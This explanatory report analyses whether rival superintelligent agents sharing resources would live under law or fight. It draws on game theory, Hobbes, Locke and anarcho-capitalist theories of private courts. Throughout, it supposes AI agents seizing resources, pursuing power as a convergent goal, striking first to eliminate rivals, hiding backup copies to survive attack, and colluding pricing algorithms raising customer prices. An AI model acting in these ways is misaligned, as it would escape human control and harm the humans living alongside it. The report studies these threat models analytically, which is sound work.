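# Whether Superintelligent Agents Would Live Under Law or Fight

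## What is being asked, and the terms needed

A superintelligence is an agent much more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. Much of the writing on the subject is about what one such agent would do to humanity. This report is about whether several of them would settle their disputes with one another by law or by force, if they wanted different things and had no ruler above them.

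Philosophers have long asked this about people in a state of nature, where no common power can enforce rules or agreements. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected such people to be at war until one power ruled them. Anarcho-capitalists, who hold that competing private firms could supply law, courts and protection without a state, expect that rivals who stand to lose much by fighting will set up their own courts.

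### Two agents and one star

Suppose that two superintelligences, A and B, share a star system. A wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can, and B wants to make as many paperclips as it can. Each of these is a terminal goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. Neither agent objects to the other's goal, but computing and manufacturing both take energy and matter, and the star system holds a limited amount of each. Humans live there too, and they are far weaker than either agent.

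Five outcomes seem possible:

1. One agent defeats the rest. A destroys or disarms B and turns the whole system over to pi.
2. Fighting continues. Neither agent can finish the other, and both spend on weapons what they would rather spend on their goals.
3. A sovereign enforces law. A sovereign is a single power strong enough to enforce rules on all the others. It might be A, or B, or some third body that they set up.
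4. Law holds without a sovereign. A and B keep to shared rules because each expects to lose by breaking them, and they take disputes to a judge whom neither controls.
5. The agents merge their goals. One new agent replaces them both and pursues a weighted mix of pi and paperclips.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence will shape the future or several will, and they call these outcomes unipolar and multipolar. Conquest and merger are unipolar, while continued fighting and law without a sovereign are multipolar. Sovereignty doesn't fit neatly under either label, since B might survive and prosper under rules that A alone decides.

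Not everyone agrees that there would be several comparable agents. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers it plausible that one AI would get far enough ahead to dominate every competitor, but describes this as "a hard call". To count agents that can copy themselves, the page defines a single AI as any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself. By this definition, a million programs that all work to calculate digits of pi are one agent.

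Evidence on which outcome to expect comes from the history of states and stateless societies, laboratory games with human players, and experiments with LLM agents (programs in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps). None of this evidence comes from superintelligent agents, so every inference about them depends on a theory of which features they would share with people, states or present-day programs.

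### Why peace is not yet the rule of law

In a truce, A and B stop fighting at a line because each has enough weapons aimed at the other. No rule limits what either may do next, no judge decides who crossed the line first, and the line moves if A builds a better weapon. In a tyranny, A disarms B and allows it, say, five percent of the star's output for as long as A pleases. This is also peaceful, perhaps more reliably so than the truce.

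The rule of law also requires general rules, known in advance and applied by impartial judges, that bind even the strongest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised 2026) distinguishes formal from procedural requirements among those usually listed. The formal requirements are that rules be general, public, clear, stable and made before the acts they govern. The procedural ones concern how officials apply the rules, above all through an independent tribunal that hears evidence and gives reasons. John Locke contrasted this kind of government with rule by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", under which nobody can tell beforehand what the ruler will decide.

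Some jurists add requirements about the content of the laws, such as respect for human rights. Others, including the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, reply that the rule of law is only one virtue of a legal system and should not be defined to include the others. The narrower sense is more useful for discussing A and B because it leaves open whether a law that bound both of them perfectly would benefit humans at all.

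The most demanding requirement is that the law also bind the strongest party. A would have to accept a judgment in B's favour even when A could take the disputed planet by force. So a sovereign that holds everyone else to published rules but exempts itself may supply law without the rule of law.

### Different goals, same resources

A and B can have different terminal goals without being enemies. In *Prefer Law to Values*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that shared law matters more than shared values, even between humans and far more capable robots. He points out that people choosing a country to retire to want cheap goods and safety from predation, and would hardly consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. Neighbours who share a retiree's tastes can even be worse, since they crowd the same hiking trails. If B mostly needs iron and A mostly needs energy,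 giving each what it uses best leaves both better off than splitting everything evenly.

Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligences, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), defines a conflict as costly when all the agents involved would have preferred some other outcome. A war between A and B is costly in this sense if it uses up energy that they could have divided to the advantage of both. This does not hold if one of them values harming the other, for example if it acts as though its aim were to minimise what the other gets. Clifton thinks such pure spite unlikely, but notes that milder forms shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight.

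A and B do have a use for the same things. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends two claims that together explain why. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including pi and paperclips. The second, which he calls instrumental convergence, is that certain means are useful for almost any final goal. An agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal then, so survival is useful even to an agent that places no value on its own life. Matter and energy are also useful for almost any goal. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources, if doing so had no downside, to check its count repeatedly. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to defend it.

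Philosophers dispute how much behaviour this predicts. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance, but he does not count the pursuit of power among the convergent goals.

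Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the camps. He models agents that maximise expected utility and shows that power is, in a certain sense, a convergent goal for them. He also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants, so knowing that power is a convergent goal may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. It helps more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

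The weaker claims are nearly enough for the example of A and B, which requires only that both have a use for more energy than half a star provides. Tarsney's result is relevant when A sees a real chance to defeat B outright, which is when the prediction that A will want to do so is strongest. But as in Thorstad's bank example, a superintelligence might value keeping to rules for its own sake. Bostrom himself warns that other superintelligences complicate these instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Game theory is the usual tool for working out those complications.

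### Three games

Suppose a boundary runs through the star system, and each agent must choose whether to respect it or seize what lies beyond it, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. A's payoffs track digits of pi and B's track paperclips, so a 2 for A can't be compared with a 2 for B.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B respects | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
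| A seizes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B respects the boundary, A gets 3 by seizing and 2 by respecting it. If B seizes, A gets 1 by seizing and 0 by respecting it. Seizing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both seize and each gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. It is the only one in the table, although both agents would prefer to get 2 each. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who are each tempted to betray the other. A binding contract to respect the boundary would get each agent 2, but in a state of nature nobody enforces contracts.

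Now change one fact. Suppose a surprise seizure wrecks so much of what it captures that it brings 1 instead of 3.

| Assurance game | B respects | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| A seizes | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual respect is now an equilibrium, because A would lose by breaking it. Mutual seizure is still an equilibrium too, since an agent that respects the boundary alone gets 0. A should respect the boundary if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If respecting it alone gave −2 instead of 0, A would need to be more than 75% sure. Two agents who both want peace can therefore end up fighting out of caution. Game theorists also call this the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

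The last game is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that a fight is ruinous and gives each player −4.

| Chicken | B respects | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A seizes | 3, 0 | −4, −4 |

The name refers to two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each agent does best to seize if the other yields and to yield if the other seizes, so the game has two equilibria in which one seizes and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each seizes at random one time in five, so both seize, with disaster for both, one time in 25. Disaster can be even more likely outside equilibrium. A does better by seizing whenever it thinks B is more than 80% likely to yield, and the same is true for B. If each is 90% sure that the other will yield, both seize. Clifton gives this as a case of miscoordination between rational agents, in which neither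 makes a mistake in its reasoning but their guesses about each other are incompatible.

Which table describes A and B depends largely on technology, because it affects how much a surprise attack gains and how much a fight destroys. Greater intelligence alone does not determine which table applies.

### When lost cooperation deters cheating

A and B would probably meet more than once. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma above period after period with no known end, and each respects the boundary until the other seizes, then seizes in every later period. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Whether it keeps the peace depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values the next period relative to the present one.

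Respecting the boundary for ever brings A 2 in each period:

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

Cheating brings 3 now and 1 in every later period:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Respecting is at least as good when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. With δ at 0.9, honest dealing is worth 20 to A and cheating 12. With δ at 0.3 cheating wins, by about 3.4 to 2.9. More generally, write T for the temptation to cheat, R for the reward of mutual respect and P for the payoff under punishment. The threat then deters when

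δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A larger prize for cheating raises the bar. If T were 10 instead of 3, δ would have to reach 8/9.

An agent like A, which wants digits of pi whenever they come, seems to have little reason to prefer early ones, so its patience might be very high. But the risk that the relationship ends for some outside reason lowers its effective patience. If that risk is one in ten each period, a δ of 0.9 falls in effect to 0.81. If B needs two periods to notice a theft, during which A collects 3 each time, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. A known last period is worse, because both agents would seize in it. Neither then has anything to lose by seizing in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

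The calculation also assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. If A can eliminate B with a first strike, and so get 3 in every later period instead of 2, A will strike however patient it is. For superintelligences, the victim's survival may be the most doubtful assumption.

### What the folk theorem permits

The calculation above is one case of a more general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Under this theorem, if the players are patient enough and play without a known end, almost any division of payoffs can be a stable equilibrium. The division must be one the game can produce, and it must give each player more than that player could guarantee itself whatever the others do.

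In the prisoner's dilemma that guaranteed floor is 1, since an agent that always seizes never gets less. Equal respect gives each agent 2, which exceeds the floor. If B always respects the boundary and A seizes in four periods out of ten, the averages are 2.4 for A and 1.2 for B, which also exceed it. B tolerates the seizures because refusing would lead to open conflict, where B would get only 1. The theorem also permits an arrangement in which both seize in nine periods out of ten and rest in the tenth, for an average of 1.1 each. Permanent fighting, at 1 each, is an equilibrium even if the agents have no patience.

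The theorem shows that patient agents could keep rules without a sovereign, but it gives no reason to think they would. Which equilibrium they reach depends on something else, such as history, expectations, or a proposal that both sides notice first. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that greater capability will not settle this on its own and may make matters worse, because when a stronger optimiser exploits an existing arrangement, everyone else has more reason to abandon it. This is a position paper, and its evidence comes from systems much weaker than superintelligent agents.

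One of their examples is about who gains when the selection goes smoothly. Pricing algorithms that interact in a market can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. This is stable, peaceful cooperation among the sellers, but their customers pay higher prices because of it.

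## Hobbes's argument for war and for a sovereign, and its game models

The folk theorem doesn't determine whether A and B would settle into mutual respect or permanent fighting. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave reasons to expect fighting among people without a ruler, even if most would rather live in peace. His argument, in chapters 13 to 18, relies less on human wickedness than people often think.

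### From equality to war

Chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, begins with the claim that people are roughly equal. Hobbes accepts that some are stronger or quicker than others, but he argues that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Because their abilities are close, each also has about as much hope as the others of getting what he wants.

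Hobbes then names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Competition starts when two people want something they cannot both enjoy. Anyone who plants a field and builds a house on it can expect others to join forces and take his harvest, and perhaps his life. Whoever takes the farm is then in the same danger from the next group.

Everyone expects this, so they distrust each other. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable precaution is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody else could be a threat. Some people also enjoy conquest and take more than their safety requires. Others would be happy to stay within modest bounds, but if they only defend themselves, they will eventually face a neighbour who has kept gaining power. So peaceful people have to expand as well. Much of the argument's force comes from this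 step, because with it, a few aggressors and everyone else's caution are enough to cause general war.

Glory adds fights over reputation, set off by "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period in which people are plainly ready to fight. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. So the truce between A and B, with weapons aimed across a line, is war even if nobody ever fires. People at war don't farm, build or trade by sea, because they can't count on keeping the results, and their life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". They also have no property or justice, because there is no law to define either.

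As evidence, Hobbes asks why the reader locks his doors in a country with laws and armed officers. He also points to civil wars, to peoples in America who he thought had no government beyond the family, and to kings. With no common power over them, kings stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Hobbes adds that this does not cause the misery that lone individuals would suffer, because kings use these defences to keep up their subjects' industry. A and B would be more like kings than lone farmers, since each would run a large productive economy, so even on Hobbes's account they might be rich while in a state of war.

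### Why promises need a sword

Hobbes thinks it is rational for people to leave this condition, and in chapter 14 he describes how. In the state of nature each person has a right to anything that might help him survive. He should be willing to give up that right if others do too, and to keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself.

Agreements to disarm are difficult because one side has to go first. Suppose A agrees to dismantle its weapons in January and B agrees to follow in February. If A disarms and B does not, A is at B's mercy. Hobbes holds that without a common power, any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void. He writes in chapter 17 that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words".

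Chapter 15 considers the case in which A has already disarmed. Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks that justice doesn't exist and that B may sensibly break its word if this pays. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive the state of nature without allies, and that others would accept a known promise-breaker as an ally only by mistake. Because B can't count on such mistakes, betraying A is unwise even if it happens to turn out well.

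It may seem unclear why anyone needs a ruler if keeping agreements is reasonable without one. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* argues that Hobbes's reply to the Foole shows he saw ample room for agreements under anarchy. Chapters 14 and 15 of *Leviathan* are consistent if chapter 14 is mainly about performing first and chapter 15 about performing second. But B's good reasons to perform second help A only if A is confident that B sees them.

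### A ruler outside the contract

Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that alliances do not solve the problem. When groups are small, a few extra fighters on one side are enough to win, which invites attack. A large group without a common judge may unite against an invader, but its members turn on each other once the invader has gone.

Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to hand their power to one man or one assembly. Each person promises every other to treat the ruler's acts as his own, on condition that the others do the same. In chapter 18 Hobbes concludes that the sovereign cannot break the contract, because he has promised nothing, and that subjects cannot accuse him of injustice, because they have authorised whatever he does. If the sovereign had made a contract with his subjects, no judge could settle a dispute about it, and they would have to resort to force again.

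Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to make the laws, judge disputes, command the army and decide on war and peace, because he thought that dividing these powers led to civil war. Piirimäe (2006) describes this as a choice between risks, since Hobbes thought that unlimited power may do harm, but less than a return to the state of nature would. A sovereign can also arise by conquest, when the defeated submit in exchange for their lives. So if A beat B and spared it in return for obedience, Hobbes would count A as a full sovereign.

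### Which game Hobbes describes

The philosopher David Gauthier read the state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma played once. In that game A seizes even when certain that B will respect the boundary, so distrust plays no part and better information about B would not prevent the seizure. A sovereign could prevent it by taking more than 1 from anyone who seized. Seizing would then bring less than 2 when the other side respects the boundary and less than 0 when it doesn't, so both agents would do better to respect the boundary.

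Several economists at the Center for Study of Public Choice, an American research group, used the same game in the 1970s. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, report that Winston Bush, Gordon Tullock and James Buchanan each concluded that people without a state would waste effort preying on one another and would gain by setting up an enforcer. Their colleague J. Patrick Gunning imagined a pygmy and a giant who could not make a contract until a super-giant arrived to enforce it.

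Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton treated the dilemma as repeated, which makes Hobbes's conclusion harder to reach because patient players can keep the peace with a strategy like grim trigger. Hampton explained the war by arguing that many people are too short-sighted to see what they lose by cheating, which is a weak reason to expect war between superintelligences. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, complains that Hobbes in effect considers only a single round. In Taylor's own model, many players meet repeatedly, and cooperation can last if each player cooperates only on the condition that the others do.

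Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, rejects both versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Hobbes's rule about giving up rights when others do so suits people who prefer mutual peace to any other outcome and fear only that they will keep the peace alone. Moehler still agrees with Hobbes that the sovereign must always punish the Foole, if necessary by exile or death. But if A and B are in an assurance game, anything that made each confident that the other would keep the peace might replace much of what a sovereign does, and an inspector who could look inside both arsenals might be enough.

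Hobbes's people don't all want the same thing, though. Dodds and Shoemaker, in *Why We Can’t All Just Get Along* (2002), distinguish moderates, who have the preferences of the assurance game, from dominators, who have those of the prisoner's dilemma. A moderate who knows they have met a dominator expects the dominator to seize, and so seizes too. More often, the moderate doesn't know which type they have met. Chung, in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), argues that Hobbes took this sort of uncertainty, more than selfishness, to be the main cause of war, and that the value people put on their own lives contributes a lot to that outcome.

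In the version of the assurance game where respecting the boundary alone gives −2, A needs to be more than 75% sure that B will respect it too. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is a dominator, it can be at most 70% sure, so it seizes. If B is actually a moderate with the same doubt about A, two agents that both prefer peace go to war. If an unanswered attack would nearly destroy the victim, at a payoff of −18, A must be more than 95% sure, and believing there is a 6% chance that B is a dominator is enough to start the war.

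In *War or Peace?*, Vanderschraaf (2006) has the players learn from experience instead of assuming that they know each other's motives or odds. His populations settle into either peace or war depending on where they start, but a small share of dominators can gradually lead everyone into war. He concludes that war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances.

As a crude example, suppose 100 agents share a region. Five are dominators, who always seize, and the other 95 are moderates. Ten moderates start seizing when more than 4 agents do, ten more when more than 14 do, ten more when more than 24 do, and so on. The five dominators set off the first ten moderates, those fifteen set off the next ten, and eventually all 100 are seizing. If the first ten moderates had tolerated one more seizing agent, all 95 moderates would have stayed peaceful.

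All of these games include an outcome in which both sides do reasonably well. Eggers argues in *Hobbes and game theory revisited* that the war ultimately comes from situations with no such outcome, because two people need the same vital good and only one can have it. Such situations would matter less to A and B, who can divide energy and matter very finely. They could matter if A and B fought over something indivisible, such as a single position from which either could destroy the other.

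### How decisive is an advantage in weapons?

These tables allow only two choices, to respect or to seize. In practice A would also choose how much of its energy to spend on weapons. Economists describe what the weapons achieve with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. If A has weapons G_A and B has G_B, the commonest version is

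p_A = G_A^m / (G_A^m + G_B^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness parameter. If A has twice as many weapons as B, A wins about 59% of the time when m is 0.5 and about 89% when m is 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that m can be read as a measure of noise, since luck has less effect on who wins when m is higher.

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asks when anarchy can last. He defines it as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A later reprint of the article gives as examples gang warfare in Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and elephant seals fighting over females. Such systems can be orderly, since each contestant balances using what it holds against fighting for more.

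According to Hirshleifer, this order lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, which requires a low enough m, and each contestant's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to hierarchy, with one contestant on top, or to what he calls amorphy, where nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

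The threshold for m is 1, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose A starts with twice B's territory, both put the same fraction of their territory's output into weapons, and the formula then decides how they share the territory in the next round. The ratio of their holdings is raised to the power m each time:

| Round | A's holdings divided by B's, m = 0.5 | A's holdings divided by B's, m = 1.5 |
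|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 33 |

When m is below 1, A's lead shrinks and the two coexist. Above 1 it snowballs until A has nearly everything.

*The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production* (Hausken, 2006) finds that this result depends on treating each side as a single actor. If each side is a group whose members would rather leave the fighting to others, anarchy can remain stable even with m above 1. Human armies have shirkers, but a superintelligence whose copies all share its goal would have none, so Hirshleifer's model, in which anarchy is less stable, probably fits A and B better.

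Anarchy can also be stable and very wasteful. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, models two countries that divide their resources between guns and butter, and then share all the butter according to the contest success function. Give A and B 100 units of energy each, and let G be the amount that each spends on weapons. At equal arms, one more unit of weapons wins A an extra m(100 − G)/(2G) units of output. It also costs A half a unit, since A would have kept half of whatever it made instead. Setting the two equal gives

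G = 100m / (1 + m)

When m rises from 0.5 to 2, each agent's spending on weapons rises from 33 units to 67. Neither gains an advantage, but their output falls by half. Even at m = 2, a lead does not grow from one fight to the next, because each agent starts with its own 100 units regardless of earlier fights. The shares can represent either the odds in a war or the terms of a settlement made under threat of war, so the model also describes Hobbes's gladiators, who spend heavily on weapons and may never use them.

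In this model, the less productive side also arms more, because it gives up less by doing so. If m is 1 and A makes twice as much as B from each unit of energy, A spends 44 units on weapons and B spends 62. A produces three quarters of the output but ends up with 41% of it. Skaperdas compares this to the peoples of Central Asia who repeatedly conquered richer settled states, though he warns that the pattern doesn't hold in every version of the model.

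An abstract of an earlier paper, Skaperdas (1992), reports that even a single meeting without property rights need not end in conflict, and that cooperation is compatible with one side dominating the other. Whether anyone arms at all depends on the formula. In the one above, a single weapon against none wins for certain, so complete disarmament can't last. The main alternative makes the odds depend on the difference between the two arsenals:

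p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G_B − G_A)))

If each agent has 100 units, neither gains by arming when k is 0.01 or less. When k is 0.01, a ten-unit lead raises the chance of winning from 50% to only 52.5%. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that this formula always leads to exactly one equilibrium, which may be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

More contestants do not seem to make the balance safer. In the model from *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch 2017), many small kingdoms fight incessantly until one begins to expand. In Papazyan's (2026) model, families build up power over time, and in large societies unchecked competition generally leaves power and resources with a few. These results depend on assumptions about how weapons work, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions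 even for human wars. A defender's advantage also matters. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version with such an advantage, if m is 1, a defender who wins 80% of the time at equal arms has at least an even chance against an attacker with up to four times its weapons. Nobody knows what m or the defender's advantage would be for superintelligences.

### Hobbes's premises without human beings

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019) argues that Hobbes's account of human nature applies strikingly well to AI agents, and tests this on simulated agents that elect a sovereign. Of Hobbes's premises, equality seems the most likely to fail for superintelligences. Hobbes bases equality of mind partly on experience, "which equal time, equally bestows on all men". If B ran a thousand copies of itself that pooled what they learned, it could gather something like a thousand years of experience in one year.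 A war with A might then be brief and end in conquest. A could watch for the hardware that the copies need, but B might find ways to run more of them on the same machines.

A plot can kill Hobbes's strongest man because he has only one body, but an agent with backup copies hidden on a hundred moons is much harder to kill. If both agents had such backups, neither could destroy the other in a surprise attack, so each would have less reason to strike first out of fear, and a victim would be more likely to survive and retaliate. But neither could ever be sure that it had found all of the other's copies, or that the other had disarmed as promised. Backups might therefore make war less urgent but disarmament harder to agree on.

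Glory may disappear as a motive for fighting, since an agent that wants only to compute digits of pi has no pride to hurt. It might still punish small insults if it thought that letting them pass would encourage theft. To an observer, this would look much like the quarrels over a word or a smile that Hobbes attributed to glory.

An agent can distrust another without emotion if it doubts what the other wants or will do and would lose a lot by guessing wrong. It can also be a dominator without enjoying conquest. Hobbes's moderates are content within modest bounds, but an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is never content and will seize resources whenever that yields more paperclips. Agents whose goals are easy to satisfy, or who value keeping rules for their own sake, would make better moderates. Hobbes's reply to the Foole relies on everyone needing allies, so it is weakest for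 the strongest agent, which would need none if it could beat all the others together.

### Locke's objection to the remedy

Even if Hobbes is right about the war, Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains an objection to his absolute sovereign. Locke agreed that the state of nature has serious drawbacks, chiefly that people judge their own disputes and favour themselves. But an absolute monarch also judges his own disputes, and his subjects have nobody to appeal to. Locke thought it absurd that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by agreeing to be eaten by lions. He considered one man in command of 100,000 others more dangerous than 100,000 separate men.

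Hobbes answered that anyone with the power to judge and punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign, and the same question would then arise about them. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to bind the strongest party, but it doesn't show that B should accept A as its ruler. Human kings sleep, grow old and depend on soldiers who may desert them, but a ruling superintelligence might have none of these weaknesses. If B submitted and A later turned on it, B might never get a second chance.

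Locke's account suggests a smaller remedy than Hobbes's sovereign. In *Locke’s state of nature and its epistemic deficit*, Chung argues that war in Locke's state of nature comes mainly from differing beliefs and from doubt about whether others are morally motivated to enforce the law of nature. He proposes an "ultra-ultra-minimal state" that only resolves these problems of knowledge. For A and B, this could be a body with no army that inspected both and published what it found. It would help little if A already knew that it could win.

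## The anarcho-capitalist argument for law without a state

Locke objected that an absolute sovereign judges his own disputes, and he wanted a government under law instead. Anarcho-capitalists think that courts and police could operate without any government. They point to medieval Iceland and to merchants' courts as partial precedents, but their argument is mainly economic. Its best-known versions come from two Americans, David Friedman and Murray Rothbard. Both assume that a firm which has to pay for its own battles will look for a cheaper way to settle disputes, even if people are no kinder than Hobbes thought.

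### A stolen television

Friedman, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (second edition, 1989), imagines a society in which people buy protection from private firms, much as they buy insurance. In his example, he comes home to find his television missing. His protection agency, Tannahelp, checks the camera it installed in his living room, which shows a man named Joe Bock carrying the set out of the door. A Tannahelp agent asks Joe to return it with ten dollars for the trouble. Joe denies the theft. The agent replies that six large employees will collect the set in the morning, and Joe answers that his own agency, Dawn Defense, will protect him from burglars.

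If Dawn sends eight men to meet Tannahelp's six, they will fight. Both firms may then have to pay their staff more for the risk and charge their customers more, and a third firm, Murbard, will undercut them. So Tannahelp calls Dawn and proposes a reputable arbitrator. If the arbitrator finds Joe innocent, Tannahelp pays Joe and Dawn for their time. If he finds Joe guilty, Dawn stands aside while Tannahelp takes the television.

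Friedman regards this phone call as a stopgap. Established agencies would expect such disputes, and each pair would agree in advance on a court to settle them. Agreeing in advance matters because a thief who could choose his court after the theft would pick a lenient one or none. But before anyone has accused him, even a thief wants a law that protects his own property.

Rothbard, in *For a New Liberty* (revised edition, 1978), describes how to settle a dispute between people who use different courts. Jones accuses Brown of theft before the Prudential court, which finds Brown guilty. Brown then goes to his own court, Metropolitan. If it also finds him guilty, the matter is over and Prudential's marshals may act. If it finds him innocent, the two courts pick an appeals judge, whose ruling is final. Under Rothbard's rule, a decision by any two courts binds everyone, so Brown can't keep appealing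 indefinitely.

That rule has to be in force before the dispute starts. Rothbard assumes that all the courts have pledged to follow a legal code based on non-aggression against people and property. This is a large assumption, since general agreement about law has to replace Hobbes's sovereign. Friedman's version needs less agreement, because each pair of agencies can settle on its own court and rules.

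The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2009, credits Rothbard with showing that such a system is a plausible Nash equilibrium. If everyone expects the courts to keep working, an agency that stops settling disputes peacefully faces soaring costs and loses most of its customers. If an agency turns to extortion, Rothbard expects the others to band together against it. But Caplan adds that many other equilibria have occurred in history. He thinks that if the American government dissolved itself overnight, violent chaos would follow because almost everyone would expect it.

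### Law as a product

In Friedman's system, nobody legislates. Protection agencies pay courts fees and choose those whose law their customers want to live under, so courts compete to offer good law. When two agencies' customers want different laws, the agencies have to bargain.

Friedman's example is the death penalty. A court that imposes it is worth $20,000 a year to the customers of one agency, and a court that doesn't is worth $40,000 a year to the customers of another. The second agency pays the first $30,000 a year to accept a court without executions. The second agency then raises its total fees by $35,000 a year, while the first cuts its total fees by $25,000. Each agency and each group of customers comes out $5,000 a year ahead.

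Who pays whom depends on where the bargaining starts. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), Friedman accepts that without a deal the two agencies would settle their dispute by force, so the starting point depends on what each can threaten. He expects most of these threats to have been made in the past, because agreements between agencies, like national borders, wouldn't change each time one side became a little richer. Other agencies would resist anyone who tried to reopen old agreements.

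Bargaining in pairs also leaves out everyone else. *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (Friedman, 1994) describes nineteenth-century whalers, who had efficient rules for when one ship harpooned a whale and another brought it in. Any two captains gained by agreeing on such a rule. A limit on the total catch would have helped only if nearly all captains kept to it. No such limit arose, so the whalers hunted one species after another almost to extinction. A and B might likewise agree on who owns each asteroid and still ruin something that a third party needs.

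### Why the loser would comply

Hobbes would ask why Dawn keeps its promise to stand aside. Friedman's answer in the same essay uses an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people can share a dollar if they agree how to split it. Each wants the other to believe he will accept no less than ninety cents, so neither believes the other's claims. They will probably settle on fifty cents each, because that split stands out. An outcome that both sides see as unique in this way is called a Schelling point.

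Two farmers in the state of nature, about equally strong, might settle on the stream between their farms as a boundary. If one then demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse, even though he would lose more by fighting than by paying, because once he has paid anything, no natural limit remains on what he might have to pay next.

An agreement creates a new Schelling point. Suppose your neighbour agrees to cut down a tree that shades your orchard in return for a bushel of apples. He cuts it down, and you refuse to hand over the apples. He is no stronger than before, but his threat to damage the orchard unless you pay is more credible, because he is now trying to restore what you both agreed rather than move you off the status quo. Friedman argues that contracts can enforce themselves in this way without police, and that the laws of an ordinary society are an elaborate network of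 such expectations.

This answers Hobbes only in part, by explaining why a particular boundary or contract can be stable between parties who both fear a fight. In a later essay, *A Positive Account of Rights*, Friedman compares people defending their rights to territorial birds and fish, which fight harder the further an intruder comes. He says the intruder usually retreats, since a fight to the death is a loss for both, unless it is much stronger than the defender.

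### Nozick's dominant agency

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that competing protection agencies would turn into a state without anybody intending it. Suppose two agencies fight. If one usually wins, the other's customers leave for it. If each wins near its own base, customers sort themselves by territory. If the two are evenly matched, they set up a common court to avoid more damaging battles, which makes them parts of one system. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system of protection.

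A few independents may still insist on enforcing their own rights. The dominant agency forbids them to use unreliable methods against its customers, because innocent people might be punished. Nozick thought that the agency owes the independents compensation for this disadvantage, and that the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. The agency now controls the use of force in its area and protects everyone there, which makes it a minimal state.

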